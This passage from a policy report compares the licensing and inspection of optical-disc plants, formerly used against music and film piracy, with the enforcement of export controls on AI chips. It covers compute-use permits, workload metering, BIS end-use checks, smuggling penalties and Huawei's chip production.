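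Anyone checking a declaration could compare it with what the developer's chips could do. Suppose a company declares 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the EU threshold, and its records show that it used 10,000 H100s for 60 days. At peak speed, those chips could have performed 5.1 × 10²⁵ operations, so the declaration implies that they ran at under 18% of peak, about half of DePue's assumed rate. The company might have used the chips for other work or managed them badly, so the gap would justify further questions but would not prove the declaration false.

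This check reveals little about customers beyond how many chips a project used and for how long. It also depends on the developer declaring the project, which the contractor using the hospital's chips at night would not do.

### Permits that unlock a chip

The chip itself can also enforce the limit. In a design called offline licensing, a chip works only while it has a permit that has not been used up.

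1. The regulator issues a permit, a short digital message that names one chip and allows it a set number of operations.
2. The regulator signs the message with a secret key, and the owner loads it into the chip.
3. The chip checks the signature, and a serial number in the message that prevents the owner from loading the same permit twice.
4. A counter in the chip subtracts operations as it works. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until it receives another permit.

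A well-chosen allowance can separate the two uses of the hospital's chips, even though the permit does not identify the work. If reading scans takes a tenth of a chip's peak speed for 12 hours a day, each chip needs about 4 × 10²⁰ operations a quarter. A permit for 5 × 10²⁰ would cover that comfortably. If the chip also trained a model at 35% of peak every night, the permit would run out in 26 days. The hospital would have to ask for more, and the regulator could ask why, though researchers training a tumour detector would have to answer the same question.

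A smuggled chip would also stop working once its permit ran out, wherever it was. James Petrie, a researcher who published a version of the design in 2024, argued that makers might add it to some existing chips within a year by changing their built-in software. Public documents suggested that the H100 already had the security features the design needed. Petrie acknowledged that an owner with the right equipment could attack the hardware, but expected this to be expensive and hard to repeat across thousands of chips.

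In 2024, researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, proposed a related limit. Each chip would communicate at full speed only with a fixed group of other chips. A small group of chips could still run a model or do scientific work, but their owner could not easily join thousands of them into a training cluster. The limit requires no permit and gives the regulator no information. It would be less effective against developers who learn to train over slow connections.

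Intel has sold parts of such a system. Some of its server processors from 2023 came with features that stayed off until the customer bought a signed certificate and loaded it into the chip. A customer who hacked one of these features would have saved a modest fee. Someone who unlocked thousands of smuggled AI chips could save hundreds of millions of dollars, so the locks on those chips would have to be far stronger.

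Permits can reveal very little about customers. The regulator learns which chips sent renewal requests and roughly how much work they did. The main objections are that the issuing government can refuse permits during a trade dispute and that a fault in the system could stop machines in hospitals. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in August 2025 that its chips should have no kill switches, shortly after Chinese regulators questioned the company about supposed back doors in the H20.

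Supporters reply that an offline permit is not a remote off switch, because the regulator cannot cancel one that the owner has already loaded. That is true only until the permit expires, when the regulator could decline to issue another. Long permits, and chips that slow down instead of stopping, would reduce the danger to honest users but would also give smugglers more computing. A regulator could issue a year's allowance to a hospital and a month's to an unfamiliar reseller, but it would then need to know who each customer is.

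### Metering and classifying work

A less intrusive system would measure work without blocking it. Cloud companies already meter chip-hours for billing, and Nvidia's monitoring tools record how busy each chip is. A meter in the chip could sign its readings so that operators could not edit them the way they can edit an ordinary log. The meter would record the hospital's nightly activity, but not whose model was running.

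Yonadav Shavit, the computer scientist who argued for tracking chips in 2023, proposed a way to check afterwards how they had been used. Each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model weights it was working on, which is a short code computed from the weights that can't be used to reconstruct them. The developer would later give inspectors a record of its training, including the data and settings. Inspectors would re-run a small part of the training and check that the results matched the fingerprints from the chips.

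Inspectors would need to check only a random sample of chips, as they would for a registry. If a hidden run occupied 5% of the chips at a site, a sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). Shavit's scheme would need new software on the chips, and the inspectors would see data that a developer may regard as its most valuable secret. He suggested doing the re-run on computers that both sides trust, but rival governments might find it hard to agree on which computers to use.

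Classification means trying to identify what chips are being used for without reading the customer's data. Training a large model usually keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, and they exchange results after every step, so their power use rises and falls together. Chips that answer users' questions communicate less with one another and are busier when people are awake. MIT researchers have published labelled records of chip and memory use from a university computing centre so that others can try to identify jobs this way.

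Nvidia once built a classifier that owners had reason to defeat. In 2021 it tried to keep graphics cards available for video gamers by selling a card whose software detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and roughly halved its speed. Weeks later Nvidia accidentally released software without the limit, and by May 2022 a mining company had published a tool that restored full speed on such cards. Detecting mining was also much easier than telling permitted AI use from forbidden use, because every Ethereum miner had to perform the same calculation.

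Even an accurate classifier raises many false alarms when forbidden jobs are rare. Suppose a cloud company runs 10,000 jobs a month, of which 10 are forbidden, and its classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag about 100 innocent jobs along with nine or ten forbidden ones. Ignoring small jobs would greatly reduce the false alarms. If only 200 of the 10,000 jobs used enough chips to matter, and they included all 10 forbidden ones, there would be about two false alarms, and staff could phone every flagged customer.

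Newer training methods are harder to tell apart from ordinary use. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers and then learns from the ones that score well, so a large part of the training looks like answering customers' requests. A developer could also disguise a training run by adding pointless traffic or varying its pace, though this would waste some of its compute.

Privacy is less of an obstacle than it might seem, because power and network traffic reveal little about a customer's data, though they can reveal business secrets, such as when a company has begun training a new model. Customers can already encrypt their work so that the cloud operator cannot read it, which leaves the operator with the outside signals that classifiers use. From those signals, classifiers can distinguish training from most other work and large jobs from small ones, but not a tumour detector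 from a restricted model of the same size. To tell those two apart, the operator still has to ask the customer and decide whether to believe the answer.

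## Inspecting, punishing and paying for enforcement

Customers can lie, so someone has to be able to inspect the machines on site and impose penalties. Disc regulators could usually do this under their own law, but BIS mostly has to do it in other countries, with those governments' permission.

### Entering a disc plant

APEC recommended that inspectors be able to enter a plant at any hour and seize, seal or remove its machines, discs and records. Officials could also close a plant, for example if it kept pressing after losing its licence. Malaysia closed nine illegal plants between 2001 and July 2003, which put 21 production lines out of use. Those lines could press about 73 million discs a year, based on IIPA's figure of 3.5 million per line. Seizures probably hurt pirates more than fines did, because a pirate might earn back a fine in a few nights of pressing but had to buy and import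 a new machine to replace a seized one.

Under the licensing laws, a plant agreed to surprise inspections when it took out its licence. California did not license its plants, so it needed another legal basis for them. The US Constitution's Fourth Amendment generally requires officers to get a judge's warrant before they search private premises, including businesses, but a California law of 2011 lets officers inspect commercial disc plants without a warrant or advance notice. The plant must have its records ready, including, according to the text on Public.Law, a retrievable copy of the content of every master and stamper made in the past five years.

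California relied on an exception that the Supreme Court set out in *New York v. Burger* (1987), a case about police searching a junkyard for stolen car parts. Under this exception, officers may inspect a closely regulated business without a warrant if the government has a substantial interest, surprise is necessary, and the law limits the inspection clearly enough for owners to know what to expect. The Court interpreted the exception narrowly in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), when it struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to police on demand. It said it had recognised only four closely regulated industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards.

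Disc pressing is not on that list, so a plant could challenge California's law. A similar law for data centres would be at least as vulnerable, because a data centre's customer list is a lot like a hotel register. But *Patel* still allows surprise inspections, because officers can ask a judge for a warrant without telling the owner.

### The companies that had lost money

Record and film companies had a direct reason to look for pirate plants, because they believed each pirate disc took sales from them. IFPI paid for its own investigators and for the laboratory that matched discs to moulds. Some governments gave industry bodies like IFPI a formal role. Under Nigeria's regulations, published by ICT Policy Africa, a rights owner could ask the Copyright Commission for an unannounced inspection of a plant. If the Commission accepted there was reason to suspect an offence, it had to order the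 inspection, and it could let the rights owners' experts take part.

Copyright law also let these companies claim money from disc plants. Between 1999 and 2006, plants paid nearly $90 million to bodies representing music, film and software companies, according to CDSA, the disc makers' trade body formerly called IRMA. None of those plants belonged to CDSA's certification programme, whose members checked that customers had the rights to the content before taking an order. Members refused 108 orders in two years, and CDSA warned other plants about orders for more than 2.7 million discs in 2004 and 2005.

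These figures don't show that certification made anyone behave better, because CDSA was advertising its programme and honest plants were more likely to join. The $90 million is stronger evidence, since it shows that rights holders could make a plant pay without waiting for a prosecutor.

Enforcement remained incomplete even with private money. CDSA counted 78 production lines seized worldwide in 2005, with a capacity of 340 million discs, or about 1% of the world capacity IIPA estimated for that year.

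### The United States and China, 1995 and 1996

Record, film and software companies also lobbied the US government, which could threaten a whole country with trade sanctions. In the mid-1990s, plants in southern China were pressing far more discs than China's legal market could absorb. In February 1995 the US announced 100% tariffs on about $1 billion of Chinese goods. On the day the tariffs were due to start, the two governments reached an agreement in which China promised to investigate its disc plants and require source codes on discs.

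A year later American officials concluded that many of the plants were still pressing pirate discs and threatened tariffs on about $2 billion of goods. The two sides settled again in June 1996, after China closed 15 plants. American negotiators travelled to Guangdong, the province at the centre of the trade, to check on the closures. China also tightened its rules on CD copying that year. APEC later credited China with closing "many tens" of illegal plants in the late 1990s.

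This kind of promise was fairly easy to verify, because visitors could see whether a plant had stopped working and whether its machines were still there. But they could not establish that the owners had given up the business or that no one had set up the machines elsewhere.

The United States now threatens countries over chips in a similar way. In the November 2026 rule, BIS warned that it would watch for governments that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions or tighter licensing, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). But in 1996 Washington wanted China to use its own police to close factories on its territory, while the countries it now threatens are mostly places that chips pass through or where companies rent them out.

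### How BIS checks buyers abroad

BIS inspects foreign buyers through end-use checks. An American official visits the company to see whether an exported item is where it should be and whether the company is using it as permitted. A pre-licence check happens before shipment and a post-shipment verification afterwards. Officials can rate the result favourable, unfavourable if there are signs of a violation, or unverified if they could not complete the check, perhaps because the company refused to cooperate or had disappeared.

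The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in the year to September 2025, all but 54 of them after shipment, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Export control officers, whom BIS posts to embassies and consulates, made about 88% of the checks. BIS had 12 such officers in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). If that was typical of the year, each officer made about 135 checks and had less than two working days for each, including travel and paperwork.

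By July 2026 BIS was funding 25 enforcement officials abroad and wanted 65. Kessler (2026), the head of BIS, told Congress in *FY27 BIS Budget* that the agency's enforcement resources were "spread too thin". He asked for an increase in the enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million and in enforcement positions from 299 to 669.

Checks matter most in China, but BIS makes few there. It selected 642 exports to mainland China and Hong Kong for post-shipment verification between the 2020 and 2024 financial years, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026). There were 9.3 million such exports in that time, so BIS selected about one in 14,600. Many of them were presumably harmless, so BIS must have checked a higher share of the sensitive goods. The auditors also found 23 approved checks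 that nobody had carried out. Staff had left another 76 open past their deadlines, half of them for more than a year, and BIS managers learned of these failures from the audit.

A second audit looked at 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus, of which 544 were rated favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), BIS staff choose which shipments to check by searching millions of records, largely by hand. One employee looked at shipments up to 12 months old, while another went back five years. Staff also notify the foreign government, the company or both before a visit, and such notice would have helped a disc plant's owner prepare for an inspection.

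### Needing the host country's consent

American officers have no power to enter buildings in Shenzhen or Johor. Checks in China depend on the commerce ministry, which sometimes gave American officials only half a day for a visit, a former US official told Export Compliance Daily (2022).

In October 2022 BIS toughened the consequences of refusing its checks. It added 31 Chinese organisations to its Unverified List, which names foreign parties whose reliability it cannot confirm, because it had been unable to complete checks on them. Under the new timetable described in JD Supra's *New BIS Policy Cracks Down*, BIS would begin putting a company on the Unverified List if a check had not taken place 60 days after BIS requested it. If the host government still prevented the check for another 60 days, BIS would begin moving the company to the Entity List, which would cut it off from most American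 technology.

The threat seems to have worked on China. *US Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High-Tech Chinese Companies to Entity List* reports that in December BIS took 26 Chinese companies off the Unverified List, and put nine Russian organisations on the Entity List because it had been unable to check them for at least 60 days. BIS's post-shipment checks in China and Hong Kong rose from 62 in the 2022 financial year to 238 in 2023, but China also lifted its pandemic travel restrictions during that period, which would have made visits easier anyway. The threat only works on companies that want to keep buying American goods lawfully, since a company that gets its chips from smugglers has little to lose from a listing.

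China can also make cooperation with foreign inspections an offence. In June 2026 its commerce ministry published rules on reporting violations of its controls on strategic minerals (Morgan Lewis, *Recent China Export Control Actions Signal Active Enforcement for Rare Earths*, 2026). The reportable violations include letting a foreign government conduct an on-site export-control check without authorisation (TIMEWELL, *China export control whistleblower system 2026*, 2026). China could write similar rules for data centres.

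Singapore was more helpful. In June 2025 its police joined BIS agents on a visit to Megaspeed, the cloud company under investigation, and the agents interviewed its chief executive, according to Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026).

### Prosecutions, fines and blacklisting

Kessler told Congress that BIS's criminal and civil penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. The largest recent penalties did not involve AI chips. Cadence paid $95 million in 2025 for exporting chip-design software and hardware to blacklisted Chinese organisations, and Applied Materials agreed in 2026 to pay $252 million over chipmaking equipment. Both are established companies that can afford such penalties and want to protect their reputations.

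AI chip smugglers are more likely to face criminal charges. By mid-November 2026 the Justice Department had charged 17 people in six investigations into chip smuggling, according to Legal 500. In one, prosecutors accuse three people, including a co-founder of the server builder Super Micro, of conspiring to send $2.5 billion of its servers to China. They face up to 20 years in prison if convicted. In another, prosecutors allege that a network tried to send at least $160 million of Nvidia chips to China after replacing their labels with those of an invented brand, "Sandkyan". The owner of a Houston company had pleaded guilty, according to Savov in *US detains two for allegedly smuggling $160 mn Nvidia AI chips*.

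The maximum civil fine is twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000 per violation. David Peters, who runs BIS's enforcement arm, has said this is too little to deter people, according to Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement*. Suppose a reseller buys $10 million of chips and sells them in China for $15 million, so that the scheme makes $5 million and the fine could reach $20 million. Looking only at the money, the reseller breaks even if the chance of being caught is:

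5 ÷ 20 = 25%

Below that level, smuggling is profitable on average. Prison and the seizure of the proceeds would make it less attractive, but they do little to deter an owner who lives beyond the reach of American courts and whose company has no money.

BIS can blacklist a company without proving a crime in court. It added 142 names to the Entity List in 2025 but has reportedly refused to list dozens of Chinese technology firms, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours tougher controls. Megaspeed joined the list 17 months after the visit to its premises. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell accused the Commerce Department of delaying despite repeated warnings. Investigators sometimes have good reason to wait, because listing a suspect alerts it to their interest, but that reason is weak here,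 since agents had already questioned the company's chief executive.

### Who pays

BIS's enforcement arm had a budget of $87 million in the 2025 financial year and brought in about $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution, or 3.2 times its cost. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Congress that agents bring in 3 to 10 times what they cost, according to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*. BIS doesn't keep the money, so it still needs Congress to approve any larger budget.

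These returns are also a poor guide to how well BIS enforces the chip rules. BIS imposed about $258 million of civil penalties in the first six and a half months of the 2026 financial year, $252 million of it on Applied Materials. An agency that judged itself by revenue would pursue large equipment makers and leave small smugglers alone. An inspection that finds every chip in place brings in no money, even though the prospect of inspection may have kept the chips there.

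### Whether chip sellers have a reason to look

Record companies lost money when plants pressed pirate discs, but Nvidia has already been paid by the time somebody smuggles its chips, and it profits as much from a smuggler's order as from any other. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in Asian buyers because it depends on a few very large American customers. ChinaTalk says fear of that dependence helped push it towards Asian cloud companies and China.

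Nvidia's handling of Megaspeed supports both sides of the argument. According to the US government, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed more than a year before BIS blacklisted the company. Yet Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* reports that in October 2025, when the New York Times covered Megaspeed's purchases of about $2 billion of Nvidia processors, Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had any ties to China. Nvidia may have had another reason to stop selling that the government's statement doesn't give. In November 2026, Nvidia announced the resignation of its chief executive, Jensen Huang, amid an independent investigation into national security concerns that the press had raised.

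TweakTown's *US government asks NVIDIA how its AI GPUs have ended up* quotes Nvidia's argument that grey-market resale is "a burden on our business, not a benefit". Nvidia has some reason to believe this, because every smuggling scandal makes Congress more likely to restrict its lawful sales, and the November rule gave suppliers a duty to check the data centres they supply. Two weeks after that rule, Nvidia ordered foreign cloud companies to install its tracking software. This suggests that sellers police their customers when the government makes failing to do so expensive.

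Sellers' inspections can still be weak. In 2024, at the Commerce Department's request, Nvidia asked Dell and Super Micro to make spot checks on customers in Southeast Asia. TweakTown reports that five people involved in smuggling said they had passed Super Micro's inspections. Some customers had copied the serial numbers of the servers they bought onto other servers. Attestation would make such checks harder to fool. Prosecutors later charged Super Micro's co-founder, so a seller's inspectors may also be checking deals that their superiors approved.

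American AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic may be the closest equivalent to record companies, since they gain if Chinese competitors have fewer chips. But they can't sue a smuggler for lost sales as a record company could sue a plant, so they have less to gain from paying investigators. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, introduced in Congress in 2025, would create a similar incentive for individuals by giving people who report export violations a share of the fines.

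Avellar suggests that BIS could accredit private auditors, which would add inspectors without adding government staff. The auditors would need protection from commercial pressure if the companies they inspected chose and paid them.

### Random and scheduled visits

Suppose a country has 200 data centres and inspectors can make 50 visits a year. On a fixed rota, they would visit each site every four years. An owner who had just passed an inspection could sell chips for four years without expecting another visit. The "periodic" audits in the Chip Security Act have the same weakness.

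If inspectors instead drew 50 sites at random each year, every owner would face a 25% chance of a visit each year, even straight after an inspection. The chance of at least one visit in four years would be:

1 − 0.75⁴ ≈ 68%

The rota's one advantage is that it reaches every site. After four years of random draws, inspectors would probably have missed about 63 of the 200. A regulator could visit every site in turn and reserve some visits for recently inspected sites.

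For the reseller in the earlier example, 25% is the point at which smuggling stops paying, assuming that every visit exposes the missing chips. Advance notice would change this. If half of the dishonest owners could use the warning to borrow replacement chips that passed inspection, the chance of being caught would fall to 12.5%, and the same $10 million deal would earn an average of:

$5 million − (0.125 × $20 million) = $2.5 million

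Random checks would also help to establish how much smuggling there is. If inspectors checked 500 randomly chosen shipments and found chips missing from 10, they would estimate the diversion rate at about 2%, with a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points. BIS can't estimate the rate from its present checks, because staff choose shipments that already look suspicious. It would still need those targeted checks, because they are more likely to catch smugglers. Tavenner explains that BIS's broad aim is to find and disrupt large smuggling rings, using intelligence, trade records and tips as well as visits.

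### Finding a data centre and reading it

The raids in Paraguay showed that a covert disc plant could fit into an ordinary industrial building. A site running 10,000 AI chips draws about 10 megawatts, roughly as much as 8,000 American homes. It needs a large grid connection, cooling equipment and usually planning permission, so the government will generally know that it exists. Smaller clusters of chips are much easier to hide. A university could run 64 smuggled chips in its existing server room without anyone outside noticing.

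Once inside, an inspector has a harder job in a data centre than in a disc plant. A disc inspector could play what the plant had pressed, but a data centre inspector sees rows of similar machines, some in tenants' locked cages.

Even counting the chips takes time. If an inspector had four hours and needed five minutes to compare each eight-chip server with a list of serial numbers, they could check 48 of the 1,250 servers at a 10,000-chip site. If 2% of the servers were missing or empty, a random sample of that size would include at least one about 62% of the time (1 − 0.98⁴⁸). The inspector would still not know what the servers that were present were computing, or for whom.

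Signal timing was cheaper than visits in CSET's simulations, and Avellar thinks on-site inspections are best kept for high-risk exports. Inspectors could travel less by asking the operator to walk through the site with a camera, but Avellar warns that the operator could stage the video or generate it with AI.

### Inspectors whom both sides accept

American end-use checks cover American technology and depend on the buyer wanting to keep getting it. They don't reach AI chips that China makes for itself, and no foreign inspector checks data centres in Virginia. An international agreement could cover both. In *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024) describe a body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), that would track chips worldwide and check that developers were using compute as they had declared. They ask who the inspectors would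 be, why anyone would trust them and how they would protect what they learned.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also borrows from the inspectorates for nuclear and chemical weapons. It separates making rules, enforcing them and verifying compliance, and argues that each depends on the others. For example, auditors can't identify a violation if nobody has defined one. The paper does not assume that governments have the political will for such a system. Avellar (2026) suggests a more gradual approach, developing inspections, customer checks and signal timing for export controls now and using them later to monitor an international agreement. That would test the methods, but China may be reluctant to accept them if the United States developed them to keep chips from it.

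Rival states might refuse to let inspectors in. China's treatment of American end-use checks suggests as much, and Bernabei and colleagues expect it would be hard to get China to join. Even allies may object. France's AI Commission complained that President Biden's 2023 order on AI reinforced American dominance. An international system could also take years to set up. The IAEA began work 11 years after the United States first proposed international nuclear control in 1946.

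Rivals have accepted inspectors before. Under a 1987 treaty banning a class of missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah. The inspectors checked what left the plants and did not need to know everything that happened inside. Inspectors could do something similar at the few plants that package AI chips, so both sides would know how many chips existed without inspecting data centres.

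Most of those plants are in Taiwan, which China claims as its own and most governments don't recognise as a state. That makes it hard for Taiwan to sign a treaty, but the IAEA already inspects its nuclear facilities under an arrangement involving the United States. China's packaging plants may be harder to include, because an exact count would show its rivals how far behind its chip industry was. Counting chips as they left the factory would not show where they went afterwards, so each side would eventually have to let the other's inspectors, or inspectors both trusted, into some of its data centres.

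## Where producers and users went instead

Licensing disc plants and counting AI chips as they leave the factory limit only the supply from the controlled factories. Pirates who lost a plant could set one up in another country or copy discs by other means, and their customers could find another supplier. How both groups responded is fairly well documented, though mostly by the industry that had asked for the controls.

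IIPA, the coalition of US copyright industries, wrote much of this record for the US Trade Representative (USTR), whose yearly Special 301 review lists countries with weak copyright protection. IIPA wanted the US to put pressure on those countries, so it had reason to make the losses look large. IIPA's *2002 Special 301 Report* (2002) put American losses from music piracy in Malaysia at $148.9 million in 2001, up from $15.6 million in 2000, although its estimate of the pirate share of the market rose only from 65% to 70%. According to a footnote, IIPA had switched from estimating what pirates earned to estimating what legal sellers lost. Its counts of plants and machines are more useful, because governments and investigators could check them.

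### Plants that crossed a border

Bulgaria's disc plants far outgrew its market in the 1990s. In January 1998 RFE/RL's *Bulgaria* (1998) reported that Bulgarians bought about a million discs a year, while the plants could press about 45 million. IIPA's *2003 Special 301 Report* (2003) put capacity at almost 70 million by March 1998 and estimated that 90% of the output was pirated and exported. The government introduced plant licensing in February 1998 and also stopped all pressing that year until each plant had a licence. Economic police watched the plants, and the main offender, Unison, closed.

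Pirate exports largely stopped, but Bulgarians kept buying pirate discs, which now came from Ukraine, Russia and Montenegro, and later Serbia. IIPA estimated Bulgaria's music piracy rate at 90% in 1998 and still 83% in 2002. Its estimate of American music losses there fell much further, from $125 million to $7.2 million, probably because the earlier figure included exports.

Ukraine became a major producer at about the time Bulgaria tightened its rules. The same syndicates may have moved there, but the timing alone doesn't prove it. There is stronger evidence that production lines later left Ukraine. According to the Ukrainian chapter of IIPA's *2003 Special 301 Report* (2003), at least two Ukrainian plants moved their lines to Belarus, Russia and Bulgaria in 2001, and one line apparently returned from Bulgaria in December 2002. Ukrainian officials had no power to stop anyone exporting the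 machines. USTR's *Watch List* (2005) names one of the plants, Armita, which had moved to Brest, just inside Belarus.

These plants left before Ukraine's licensing law took effect in April 2002, so the law can't have closed them. Their owners may have expected it, since Ukraine had promised the United States in June 2000 that it would regulate disc plants. The United States also withdrew some of Ukraine's trade benefits in August 2001. By the end of 2002 Ukraine had three working plants, down from five, with a capacity of about 30 million discs a year, less than half of IFPI's figure for 1999. Smugglers still used the country to store and forward discs pressed in Russia and Belarus.

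Plants also moved to Malaysia from elsewhere. IIPA explains that crackdowns in Hong Kong and in China, which had closed plants under American pressure, made Malaysia more attractive to the syndicates. Malaysia's licensing law took effect in September 2000, and a year later the country had 43 licensed plants with 109 production lines. At IIPA's usual estimate of 3.5 million discs per line, they could press about 380 million discs a year. IIPA knew of no applicant that the ministry had rejected, and at least two plants received licences even though officials had recently caught them pressing pirate discs.

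In 2005 the Malaysian recording industry complained that 12 of the 44 licensed plants were making pirate discs that ended up abroad, according to CDRinfo's *Malaysia Warned Over Pirated CDs* (2005). By then, Malaysian officials were visiting plants far more often. *Gov't, self-regulation seen as best defense vs disc piracy* (Villafania, 2006) reports 356 raids in 2005 and about six suspended licences in 2006. Eight years after the law passed, IIPA's *2008 Special 301* (2008) counted 27 registered plants and found that factory production and pirate exports had "waned somewhat".

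At the workshop that Villafania covered, an Indonesian official said some illegal manufacturers had already moved to Indonesia. In 2007 IIPA named Indonesia as one of five countries with the worst factory piracy, along with China, Russia, Thailand and Nigeria.

### Burned discs

Hong Kong had more success in closing covert factories. Its customs officers raided and destroyed 29 between 1998 and 2001, a customs official told the same workshop. In 2004 they found no large illegal plants, according to *Commerce and Industry*, an account of the department's work that year. They did find 22 workshops with 633 disc writers, an average of 29 each. A pirate could replace a workshop's writers for a few thousand dollars and set them up in a flat.

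With enough disc writers, an operator could match a factory's output. In March 2001 Malaysian officers raided premises near Kuala Lumpur that held 440 writers, which IIPA estimated could burn 1.2 million discs a month. That is 14.4 million a year, the output of four pressing lines. The operators needed no stampers, moulds or polycarbonate, so none of their purchases would have appeared in the records that the licensing law required.

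According to IFPI's *The Recording Industry 2005 Commercial Piracy Report* (2005), worldwide sales of pressed pirate discs fell by 4% to 575 million in 2004, while sales of burned ones rose by 6% to 560 million. IFPI explained that burning labs were cheaper to start and easier to hide and move.

Licensed plants also supplied pirates who burned their own discs. In 2004 IIPA reported that Ukrainian plants were selling music pirates blank discs, often with the artwork already printed. Bulgaria licensed its disc plants but didn't require a SID code on blank discs, and by 2002 about half of the pirate discs sold there were burned.

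Factory regulation probably accounts for only part of this change. IIPA wrote in 2007 that better regulation of factories had made burning nearly the biggest threat from physical piracy. But IFPI found burned discs most common in Latin America and southern Europe, and pressed discs still dominant in Asia and Russia. If the factory laws had been the main cause, burning should have taken over first in the Asian countries that had passed them. Disc burners were getting cheaper everywhere, and pirates would have bought them even without factory inspections.

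### Downloads

The internet then took customers from both kinds of pirate disc. Joe Karaganis of the Social Science Research Council led a study of piracy in six countries. In *Media Piracy in Emerging Economies* (2010), a paper for WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, he concluded that free copying had largely replaced commercial pirate discs in rich countries and was starting to do so in middle-income ones. In many of the countries studied, the usual price of a pirate DVD had fallen from about $5 in the early 2000s to $1 by 2009.

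In Russia, by contrast, a pirate DVD still cost about $5. Karaganis attributed the price to a 2006 crackdown on small producers and sellers, which left the market to large pirates who, by many accounts, had the state's protection. Small producers were the main source of price competition in other countries.

IIPA's later complaints show the same change. Its *2011 Special 301 Report on Copyright Protection and Enforcement* (2011) concentrated on download sites and file sharing in Bulgaria, where IIPA had once complained about factories. Its *2014 Special 301* (2014) described Ukraine as a major source of online music and film piracy, although the country's street markets were still full of pirate discs.

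### How much licensing achieved

The full study, Karaganis's *Media Piracy in Emerging Economies* (2011), found that a decade of increased enforcement had no effect on the overall supply of pirated goods. It blamed piracy on high prices and low incomes, and its researchers had no stake in the factory laws. But the finding covers every kind of enforcement, from street raids to prosecutions, and the study did not examine Hong Kong, Malaysia, Bulgaria or Ukraine in depth. A law could close a country's pirate factories without changing the total amount that people copied.

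Bulgaria offers the best evidence that plant licensing itself had an effect, because the government later loosened the rules. In 2002 it relaxed controls on importing polycarbonate and stampers. That September officials revoked one company's licence after a raid, but the company sold its line and the buyer had a new licence by December. IIPA counted five working plants in its 2003 report, and USTR counted eight in 2005. IIPA complained in its *2005 Special 301 Report* that licensing was failing to prevent a return of pirate pressing. Bulgaria passed a new optical disc law in 2007, and the United States took it off the Watch List that April, citing the law and better enforcement, according to IIPA (2009).

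Licensing deserves some of the credit for the end of large-scale pirate exports from Bulgaria and the disappearance of big covert plants in Hong Kong, but not all of it, because police surveillance, raids, prison sentences and American trade threats came at the same time. It deserves almost none for the later decline of pirate discs, which customers stopped buying once they could download the contents.

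### China's own AI chips

For AI chips, the nearest equivalent to a disc plant that moved abroad is a chip industry that American rules cannot license. Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, and SMIC makes most of its newer processors. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, compared with 5.9 million chips for Nvidia. Nvidia's chips are also far more powerful. Measured by total processing performance (TPP), Huawei's output equals about 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's about 23 million, so Huawei's total is less than 4% of Nvidia's.

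Epoch AI built the Huawei estimate from the supply of memory, which is now the main limit on production.

| Huawei chip | Units in 2026 | Source of the memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

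Only 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips use high-bandwidth memory made in China. Chinese companies had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign memory before the United States restricted it in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stock to run out in 2026. Using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei could make the equivalent of about a million H100s a year by 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output.

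Other estimates are hard to compare because they count different things. *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* (2025), a Bloomberg report carried by Gulf News, put Huawei's 2026 plan at up to 1.6 million dies, including some already in stock. The 910C and both 950 models contain two dies each, so that is enough for at most 800,000 chips, about half of Epoch AI's figure. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* gives the company's revenue forecast for 2026. Spread over 1.5 million chips, that is $8,000 each, while Epoch AI assumes $20,000 for a 950DT. Both figures could be right if the 950PR, which has slower memory, sells for much less.

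Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer smaller than Huawei, aimed to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, but Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* warned that it might not have enough manufacturing capacity or memory to do so.

SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025) forecast that SMIC's capacity would no longer hold Huawei back. It put SMIC's advanced capacity at a conservative 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. SMIC still gets fewer good dies from each wafer than TSMC. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend chip takes about eight months from blank wafer to finished product, compared with about three at TSMC for similar processes.

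Huawei's output also matters more than a comparison with Nvidia's worldwide sales suggests. The nearly 880,000 unshipped chips that BIS had approved for China would have supplied about as much computing power as Huawei's whole year of production, if all of them matched an H200. A cluster with a hundredth of Huawei's 2026 chips, running at 35% of peak speed, could perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for high-impact models, in about 38 days.

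### Buying and renting in other countries

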